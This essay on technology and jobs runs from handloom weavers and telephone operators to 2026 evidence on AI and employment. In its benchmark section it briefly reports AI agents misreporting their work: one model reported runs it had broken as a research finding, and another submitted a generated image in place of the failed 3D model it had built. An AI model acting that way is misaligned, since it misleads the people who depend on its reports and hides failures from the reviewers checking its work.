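Few weavers were unemployed in ordinary years. The employer and politician John Fielden told Parliament in 1835 that most were fully employed, sometimes for 16 hours a day, and still couldn't afford enough of the plainest food. Headcount alone would have made the trade look strongest in the 1820s.

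### How much of the fall did the power loom cause?

*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, attributes the collapse in handloom weavers' pay between 1800 and 1820 to the spread of the power loom, but the dates don't fit this explanation well.

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s, but it had to stop often while a worker stiffened the threads. Inventors solved this problem in 1803 and 1804, yet even in 1819 one cotton manufacturer doubted that a power loom saved enough labor to justify its cost. By then, merchants had been cutting weavers' pay for years. According to Chapman, pay for weaving one kind of fine cotton fell from 31 shillings and sixpence in 1800 to about 22 shillings in 1810 and 12 shillings in 1820. About half of that fall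 came before 1810, and in 1813 Britain still had only one power loom for every 88 hand weavers.

Even in 1820, power looms can't have done most of the weaving. By the mid-1820s, a power loom could make up to seven and a half times as much cloth as a handloom. If the 14,150 power looms of 1820 had already been that fast, they would have done less than a third of the work. There may also have been fewer of them, since an 1823 text in the Modern History Sourcebook puts the British total that year at "not less than ten thousand".

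Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, and by another 24% in the 1820s, when power looms were spreading fastest. Power looms mattered more later, when they made it impossible for pay to recover and then ended the trade. By 1833 Britain had about 100,000 of them, enough to make more than three times as much cloth as all the remaining hand weavers.

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the boom in hand weaving also helped to end it. In his account, weavers' high pay during the boom made a labor-saving machine more valuable, which encouraged people to perfect the power loom.

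### War, easy entry and weak bargaining power

Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and the war disrupted trade. Imports of raw cotton, a rough guide to how much cloth the industry made, grew by about 320% between 1781 and 1791, about 67% over the next decade and only 40% between 1801 and 1811. This slowdown could explain why pay stopped rising. It can't explain the whole collapse, because cotton imports grew by 93% between 1811 and 1821 and pay kept falling. Chapman also rejects the war as a sufficient cause, because the weavers' distress got worse after peace came.

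Slower growth in demand hurt weavers so badly partly because almost anyone could become one. The historian Duncan Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, describes weaving as easy to learn and possible to do at home with little money. Weavers of coarse cloth, the easiest kind to weave, were already in trouble by 1788, in the middle of the boom. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, reports that weavers in the west of Scotland also faced severe competition from Irish immigrants.

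The best evidence for this explanation comes from differences among weavers. Government commissioners who investigated the trade in 1839 sorted its work by the skill and strength it required. Weavers whose work took unusual skill, or both skill and strength, still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid, whose work took neither, earned 5 or 6. Power looms took over plain cloth first, and hand weavers kept the finest and most elaborately patterned cloth longest.

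But doing work that machines couldn't do didn't protect weavers' pay if other weavers could learn it. The committee's food figures describe weavers of a cloth that power looms did not yet make, and their pay still fell by about four fifths between the late 1790s and the early 1830s. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, people who lose one kind of work crowd into the work that remains. If AI takes over most office work, pay may fall first in the remaining jobs that are easiest to enter, even if AI can't do them.

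Easy entry doesn't fully explain the fall in earnings either. In 1806, 184,000 weavers earned about £184,000 a week between them. If 240,000 weavers had shared the same sum in 1820, each would have earned 184 pence a week. They earned 99, so the total paid for hand weaving had almost halved, although the industry was making far more cloth. Weavers may have pushed rates down further themselves. Merchants paid them by the piece, and Bythell finds signs that they worked harder as rates fell. This made sense for each family, but together they put more cloth on the market.

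Weavers also had little power to resist pay cuts. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes how Parliament repealed old laws on apprenticeship and wages, which had given workers some protection, and used the Combination Acts against workers who organized to raise their pay. Employers could organize more freely. Thompson reprints an 1818 address by a cotton spinner, who complained that mill owners around Manchester refused to hire anyone whose last employer had not discharged them.

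Weavers probably did so much worse than other cotton workers because anybody with a room and a loom could weave, while the number of factory jobs depended on the number of machines. Weak bargaining power can't explain the difference by itself. Factory workers lived under the same laws, and their weekly pay stayed at about 120 pence from 1806 to 1820, though rising prices reduced what it could buy. Weavers had prospered in the 1790s without the vote.

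Bargaining power could still have helped the weavers if they had gained it early enough. They went on strike in 1808 and 1818 and petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, but it refused to set one. A minimum wage in 1808 would probably have reduced the number of weavers, but few mills could have replaced them with machines. The cost rule implies that by the late 1820s, a high minimum would mainly have led mill owners to buy power looms sooner.

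### Why weavers stayed, and where their children went

By 1820 a handloom weaver earned about a fifth less than a cotton factory worker. (Acemoglu and Johnson put the gap at more than 25%, but their figures of 99 and 124 pence work out to 20%.) The gap then widened, yet the number of hand weavers hardly changed for another decade.

Many weavers hated the idea of factory work. At home a family chose its own hours, ate together and could talk or sing at the loom. Acemoglu and Johnson quote E. P. Thompson, who wrote that entering the mill meant falling in status to "a servant or a 'hand'". Landes, another historian they cite, stresses that the weavers were unwilling to give up their independence.

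The weavers also had few other jobs to go to. Spinning had already moved into factories, no other industry in Lancashire was booming, and mills did not expand quickly until the 1820s. Mill owners often didn't want grown men. Chapman reports that the first power-loom operators were nearly all women, helped by children. In 1824 the only men in most power-loom factories were the "dressers", who prepared the thread.

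Poverty made it harder to leave cotton weaving. Some villages switched to linen, but Chapman notes that some weavers couldn't spare the few days it took to learn the work or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom, which was more than three weeks' earnings at 1830 pay.

In April 1826, during a slump, weavers in east Lancashire spent four days destroying power looms. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that about 60,000 people there, 40% of the population, were handloom weavers. It interprets the attacks as an appeal for help by people close to starvation, after petitions and strikes had failed.

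The weavers' children increasingly went into the mills. Daughters could find work there some years before many sons did. In some mills of the 1830s, one girl looked after two looms, and in others an adult and a child of nine to eleven managed three or four. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 331,000 in 1850.

Less is known about how the older weavers left the trade. E. P. Thompson argued that the trade disappeared because its members died, many of them early, and nobody replaced them. Other historians dispute both his dates and his explanation, and the Open University notes that surprisingly little research has tested the claim about early deaths.

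Ordinary retirement doesn't fully explain the fall in the number of weavers. If weavers worked for 40 years, their ages were evenly spread, and nobody joined after 1831, about 126,000 of the 240,000 would still have been weaving in 1850. Only 40,000 were, so about 86,000 must have found other work, given up or died early. The figures don't show how many did each.

### When did wages in general rise?

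For a long time, cheap cloth didn't raise other workers' pay, so workers as a group gained little to offset the weavers' losses. Acemoglu and Johnson find that average real wages in Britain hardly rose from the late 1700s to 1820, and miners in several regions earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800. Cloth was a small part of most families' spending, so even a large fall in its price left them little extra money for other things.

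Historians broadly agree that real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. They disagree about the years before that, mainly because they measure the cost of living differently. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Allen estimates 25%. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices, partly because Clark's original index gave bread too little weight in workers' budgets. Cotton factory workers gained little until about 1850.

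So a weaver who was 20 in 1806 was about 50 by the time wages in general were clearly rising. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later gains to railways and heavy industry, which created new tasks, and to trade unions and wider voting rights, which helped workers claim a share of the profits.

### How Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo at first believed that machinery helped workers. He reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but their employer would still have his capital and would use it to hire people to make something else. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor.

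Two years later, Ricardo withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that replacing labor with machinery is "often very injurious" to workers, and that their fear of it is not mere prejudice.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers for a year. They produce £15,000 worth of new necessities. He keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 for the next year's wages.

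One year an employer sets half his workers to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He is as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000 profit, but that leaves only £5,500 for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people. Using the machine, they produce £7,500 of necessities a year, which covers their wages and his profit. Total output has halved, but his profit hasn't changed, so he has no reason to go back to the old method.

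Ricardo wrote that he had been wrong to assume that total output must rise whenever owners' income rises. He presented the new example as a possibility and did not oppose machinery. In practice, he wrote, inventions spread gradually, and cheaper goods let owners save more and eventually hire more people. He also argued that a country that discouraged machines would drive capital abroad, which would be worse for its workers than using the machines at home.

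Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers probably changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819, served on a committee on poor relief, and saw a year of protests in which the weavers were clearly angry. That August, cavalry charged a huge crowd calling for political reform in Manchester, an attack that became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument about machinery from the economist John Barton in 1817.

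This evidence is circumstantial, and the chapter describes a different problem from the weavers'. In Ricardo's example, people lose their jobs because workers build a machine instead of producing food. Most weavers kept their jobs but were paid less, and much of the drop in pay came before there were many machines.

Ricardo also considers a farmer who replaces men with horses. If food that would have supported 50 men can feed horses that produce more, the farmer gains and the men lose their livelihood. In his 1830 reply to Ricardo, *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, the economist Nassau Senior accepts only two cases in which machinery can lower the general level of wages. In the first, which is Ricardo's, building the machine takes workers away from making necessities. In the second, the machine uses up more of the goods workers need than it produces. Tractors did the opposite, because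 they freed the land that had fed horses. The AI systems in Barnett's scenario could fit Senior's second case if they took land and energy away from growing food.

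## How long did switchboard operators last?

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California, 89 years after Strowger's invention. In any one small city, though, the change took only minutes, as technicians cut the telephone lines from the switchboards and connected them to automatic equipment, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

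### Why did AT&T take so long?

The economists Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021) that connecting calls was only part of an operator's job. In a large exchange, one operator took the caller's request and usually passed the call to a second, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times the first handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble with the line.

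AT&T had built the rest of its business around its operators. Its telephones had no dials, and a city subscriber's number was an exchange name followed by four digits, which a caller could say to an operator but couldn't dial. Engineers eventually put letters next to the digits on the dial so that callers could spell out the start of the exchange's name. To switch to dialing, AT&T also had to replace customers' telephones, print new directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, find new ways to handle emergencies, and get regulators to approve new prices. It used newspapers, radio and movie previews to teach people to dial, and some customers resented having to dial their own calls.

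Dependence between tasks can make automation unprofitable even when the machine is cheaper. In a simplified version of Feigenbaum and Gross's model, connecting a call and billing for it each cost 10 cents by hand and 9 cents by machine. If a person does one step and a machine does the other, passing information between them costs another 3 cents. Doing both by hand costs 20 cents, automating only the connection costs 22, and automating both costs 18. The company gains only if it automates both steps and handles enough calls to pay for the new equipment. In the O-ring model, dependence between tasks makes a worker's remaining tasks more valuable once a machine does the others, and at AT&T it also delayed automation.

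The delay was also partly due to poor machines. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 the equipment could match operators' speed and accuracy. AT&T's engineers then recommended it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%. It is hard to say how much of the first 30 years AT&T needed for improving the equipment and how much for adapting its business to it.

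AT&T had to change its telephones, its numbers and its customers' habits because the switch could do only one part of an operator's job and couldn't understand a caller who asked for an exchange by name. An AI system that can talk, read and fill in forms fits more easily into work designed for people, so the delay with AI will probably be shorter. The companies in Anthropic's interviews still had to reorganize to get the most out of AI, but none of them had to put a new machine in every customer's home first.

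Large cities switched first because manual service was hardest to run there. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As a network grew, operators had to learn more exchange names, and each call went through more operators. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the total cost of switching rises with the square of the number of subscribers, which implies that a city ten times as large saves about a hundred times as much by automating.

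This probably overstates the effect. Americans made more than four times as many calls in 1917 as in 1902, but the number of telephone workers per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12. The order in which cities switched still fits the argument. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Most small towns had to wait for better equipment or more subscribers.

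AT&T was slow to automate even though, as a regulated monopoly, it had an incentive to buy machines. Regulators set its prices to give it a return on its capital, and it often raised its rates when dial service began. State-owned telephone services took even longer. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia also started in 1912 and finished in 1991.

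### The work that was left

The number of operators kept growing for decades after Strowger's invention. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, count them in the US census. The table also shows the share of telephones in AT&T's network with dial service.

| Year | Telephones on dial | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers | Young women's share of telephone company operators |
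|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | almost none | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | almost none | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

"Young women" here means white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. AT&T hired mainly from this group and hired no Black operators until after 1940.

Across all employers, the number of operators fell by only about 5% in the 1930s, while the share of telephones on dial almost doubled. But entry-level work at telephone companies collapsed. The number of young women working there as operators fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators, most of them older, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000.

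Dial service at first replaced operators only on local calls. Companies still needed them for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work was more complex, so it went to more experienced women. Large firms, hospitals and hotels also hired operators for their own switchboards, and this employment grew sevenfold between 1920 and 1940. Local operators lasted longest in small places like Catalina, which had about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial. Telephone service took another 38 years to mechanize after 1940, when a witness told Congress that it would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years.

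The new equipment created some jobs, but mostly for other people. Telephone companies hired more mechanics and electrical engineers, nearly all of them men. They also hired more female clerks, though far fewer than the operators they had lost.

### Women already in the job

To measure what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross first had to find out when each city switched. AT&T kept no complete list, so they reviewed more than 26,000 pages of old newspapers and combined the reports with a list of large cities from AT&T's archives. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920. Cities of this size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census.

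The timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in 1939, so places like Lowell give some idea of what would have happened in places like Lawrence without the machines. Feigenbaum and Gross compare how jobs changed over the same years in cities that had switched and cities that hadn't, allowing for differences in population.

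Following individual women is harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where a descendant may already have connected a woman's records under both names. They traced about 27,500 operators, only about one in six, to the next census ten years later. They compared most of these women with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighborhood. Women with children were easier to trace, so the results give extra weight to the kinds of women who were harder to find.

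In cities that kept their switchboards, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than the comparison women to be telephone company operators ten years later. In cities that replaced theirs, the gap was 16 points. Operators over 25 lost the most. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job than they would have been without the change, and more likely to have moved away.

The women who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than operators from cities that hadn't switched. Feigenbaum and Gross rank occupations by what the typical woman in each earned in 1940, so they can't detect pay cuts within an occupation. Handloom weavers could keep their trade by accepting less pay, but an operator couldn't work without the company's switchboard.

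These effects look modest partly because up to 40% of operators left each year, so most would have gone anyway. The census, taken every ten years, also misses what happened in between. In 1933 the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, reported on 78 operators a year after dial service had displaced them. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27 had apparently done neither. Many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

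### The next cohort

In the cities that switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs made up only about 2% of young women's employment, but many more women held one at some point because turnover was high. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators.

Women who reached working age after the switch were still as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed about 0.66% of all young women in these cities, working or not. The share with any job rose by 0.03 percentage points, effectively zero. But the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so this estimate alone can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced.

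The changes in particular occupations are better evidence. The table shows, in percentage points, how the jobs of young working women changed after a city switched.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Beauticians | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Restaurants and offices must have been hiring more of these women than before. Shares must add up to 100%, so a fall in one occupation always raises the combined share of the others. But if the women had spread evenly across all other occupations, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 percentage points across the whole group instead of 0.8.

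Among the replacement jobs, typing paid about as much as operating a switchboard, but waitressing paid less. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), an early summary of the research, reports that women aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying ones. Overall employment held up, but teenagers lost access to an unusually good first job. Young people now looking for work in occupations exposed to AI could face the same problem even if they all find jobs.

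Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the new jobs, because rates usually went up. Dialing also saved little time. In the working-paper version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) calculate that it saved 2.4 seconds a call, or less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. In the terms of the task model, the productivity effect was close to zero.

Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the women AT&T no longer hired, which is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Newspaper issues with help-wanted ads for typists and waitresses also became about 20% more common after a city switched, but issues with ads for secretaries and stenographers did not. Typing and waitressing already existed, so the tasks were new only to the employers.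 They found no sign that local wages had to fall much to create these jobs, but wage data for the period are limited.

### Would it work for many occupations at once?

The economy had to replace the jobs in only one occupation, and it was already creating other jobs these women could do. About 20% of American women who worked outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, about 35% in 1920 and nearly 50% in 1950. A young woman who couldn't become an operator could learn to type, and no machine was about to take over that work. Language models can already do much of the office work that the next cohort of women took up.

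The size of the loss matters too. Secretarial and restaurant work together employed about 16% of young working women in these cities, and their share grew by a little over one percentage point, which absorbed most of the lost operator jobs. If machines had taken 20% of young women's jobs instead, these two occupations would have had to more than double to absorb most of the loss.

Feigenbaum and Gross accept that telephone automation affected a smaller share of all workers than software, robots or AI might. They reply that few uses of AI will hit a single occupation as large as telephone operators, and that local operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk today would. This is a fair defense of using the case to study a sudden loss of jobs in one occupation. But the switch took two or three years to prepare, so girls still at school had time to choose other training.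 Many smaller losses at once could also be harder to absorb than a single large one.

A general AI system becomes available almost everywhere at once. Comparing cities can't show the effect of a change like that, because it only measures differences between cities that had switched to dial service and cities that hadn't. If every city had switched in the same year, there would have been no comparison group, and displaced operators could not have moved to a city that still needed their skills.

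After the switch to dial service, young women's employment did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where other employers were not hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross also find a weaker recovery in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men. Later cohorts of women found work when other employers wanted to hire them, and automating many occupations at once could leave fewer such employers.

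## Which jobs are holding up under AI now?

AI can usually do part of the office work that a displaced person might turn to today, which was not true of typing in the 1920s. By late 2026 AI can help with almost any work done on a computer, but it seldom finishes a whole project to the standard an employer or client expects. There is no sign of mass job loss so far. The clearest losses are among people looking for their first job.

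### How much paid work can AI do?

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them unreliable at checking their own work.

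An average of 65% does not mean that AI has done two thirds of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. The time someone spends finding such a mistake is part of the reviewing time *v* in the cost rule, and it can be longer than the time needed to run the experiment properly.

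Once AI output is good enough, people can hand a task over quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on a wider range of work, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

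At that success rate, AI is often more expensive than it looks. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 a project, so each accepted project would cost about $950 if the model always spent the full amount. The real figure is lower because most projects finished under the limit, but a client would still have to inspect about six projects to find an acceptable one. A client would do much better using AI only for the kinds of work it does well, which in the first round included sound effects, logos and reports.

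Checking AI work can be difficult too. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a malformed model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. The mistake is obvious only to someone who opens the 3D file. The testers' AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%.

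The index also provides little evidence that long jobs are safer than short ones. AI succeeded about as often on projects that took a professional a long time as on quick ones. It failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but in minutes it made some digital art that would take a person hours.

AI does better when the result is easy to verify. The best model passed 45.9% of the 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. But in all these tests, the AI starts with a finished brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job. Much of a job is working out what the brief should be, and the index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client.

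The index also leaves out physical work, where machines are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use. Most of them repeat the same movements in places engineers have arranged around them, such as car factories, whereas a plumber works in a different cramped space every day. Driving is the main exception. Waymo's robotaxis were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune.

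### Who has lost work so far?

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

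Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

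The 19% gap probably overstates job losses. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes an electrician, AI-exposed jobs lose a worker and the comparison group gains one, so the same person widens the gap twice. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%.

Firms have mostly shrunk these jobs by hiring fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

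Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They can rule out several causes other than AI as the whole explanation. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Education is harder to rule out, because comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to about 9 points. With controls for interest rates and remote work as well, the gap is 8 points, and the margin of error includes zero.

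This may be because employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may mostly do what people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also reports that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

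The Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022 (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

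| Country | What the researchers measured | Young people in exposed jobs | The wider picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Full-time employees at ADP's clients | 19% fewer than if they had kept pace with less exposed jobs | No comparable gap for experienced workers |
| France | Permanent hires and total headcount | Hiring fell more than in other jobs | No discernible fall in headcount |
| Canada | Hiring | Hiring fell | Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

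The findings differ mainly on young people in jobs that AI barely affects. Their employment grew in ADP's data, but Canadian firms hired fewer of them as well as fewer young people in jobs that AI affects more. The Canadian result points to a cause that affected all young workers, such as a weak economy, though AI could still have had a smaller effect on top of that. The French comparison controls for anything that hurt all young workers equally, but not for anything that hurt office work in particular. It also covers only permanent contracts, so some firms may have switched to temporary ones.

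A fall in hiring can take years to show in headcount. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and usually hires 50 young people a year. If it hires 40 instead, its headcount is 1% lower after a year, but young people have a fifth fewer openings.

Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, find that French firms report using AI much less than firms elsewhere in the euro area, even after accounting for size and industry. French firms are also more likely to cite worries about data, privacy and ethics. In a separate survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that only 31% of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found that hiring of young workers exposed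 to AI has fallen in the United States and Britain.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weaker evidence. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, a figure cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so this is under 2% of layoffs over those six months. The French Treasury warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons.

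### Three reasons a job can hold up

Steady employment in a job exposed to AI could mean that AI can't yet do the work, that it can but firms have been slow to use it, or that people are buying more of what the job produces. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) similarly warns against treating what AI can do as a forecast of job losses. Job counts alone can't distinguish the three explanations, but other evidence can, and the steady employment would end differently under each.

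| Why the job holds up | What else we would see | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do it yet | Employers reject or redo AI's work | A better model |
| Adoption is slow | AI's work is acceptable, but few firms use it | Time, or competitors who adopt faster |
| Demand has grown | Each worker produces more, and customers buy more | Customers have enough, or AI takes the remaining tasks |

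### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Radiology has become the standard example of a failed prediction about AI and jobs. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress) that US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the real gain was about 9%. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025).

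The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, and US regulators had approved over 700 for radiology. But most of these tools look for one or a few conditions, and Mousa notes that many do worse in hospitals than in tests. To replace a radiologist's reading, a hospital would need tools for everything a scan might show, including things nobody was looking for.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and talking to patients and other doctors. If AI did all the reading and nobody had to check it, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before only if the number of scans also rose by 56%.

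That much growth has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans much faster. Mousa reports that imaging use rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors order more scans when results come back sooner, and an aging population needs more of them. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so pay rises when demand rises quickly.

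All three explanations therefore apply to radiologists, and the evidence is strongest for growing demand. Adoption has also been slow partly because regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let AI read scans alone. But the 36% figure is an average, and some radiologists work remotely and do little except read scans. Their job looks more like the truck driver's in the aleximas essay, with one main task that would be very profitable to automate.

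Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The staffing figures would look much the same if AI were a few years away from reading most scans, so they don't rule this out.

### Translators

Translators have had good machines for longer than almost any other profession. In 2016 Google said Google Translate was handling more than 100 billion words a day, which would have taken 40 million human translators working at 2,500 words a day each. Demand for translation has grown more than demand for scans, but nearly all the new work has gone to machines, because few people would pay a professional to translate a menu or a stranger's post.

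Total employment has held up better than this might suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 75,300 interpreters and translators in the United States in 2024. Their median pay rose from $49,110 in 2021 to $59,440 in 2024, slightly faster than prices. But the count combines translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech. Interpreters often work in hospitals and courts, where rules may require a qualified person. The pay figures also leave out the self-employed, a large part of the profession.

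The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has become less optimistic about jobs for interpreters and translators. It projected 20% growth from 2021 to 2031, but its next edition projected 4% from 2022 to 2032. Its record of projecting bank teller jobs is a reason not to rely on either number.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared US areas where people took up Google Translate faster or more slowly. They estimate that without machine translation, the United States would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The total number of translator jobs still grew, so a simple count would have missed the effect. Most of this effect came before language models were widely available.

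Freelancers report much larger losses. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Fewer than 800 members replied across all professions, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. On Upwork, clients posted 20% fewer translation projects and 32% fewer writing projects in 2025, according to data from the firm Vollna in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026).

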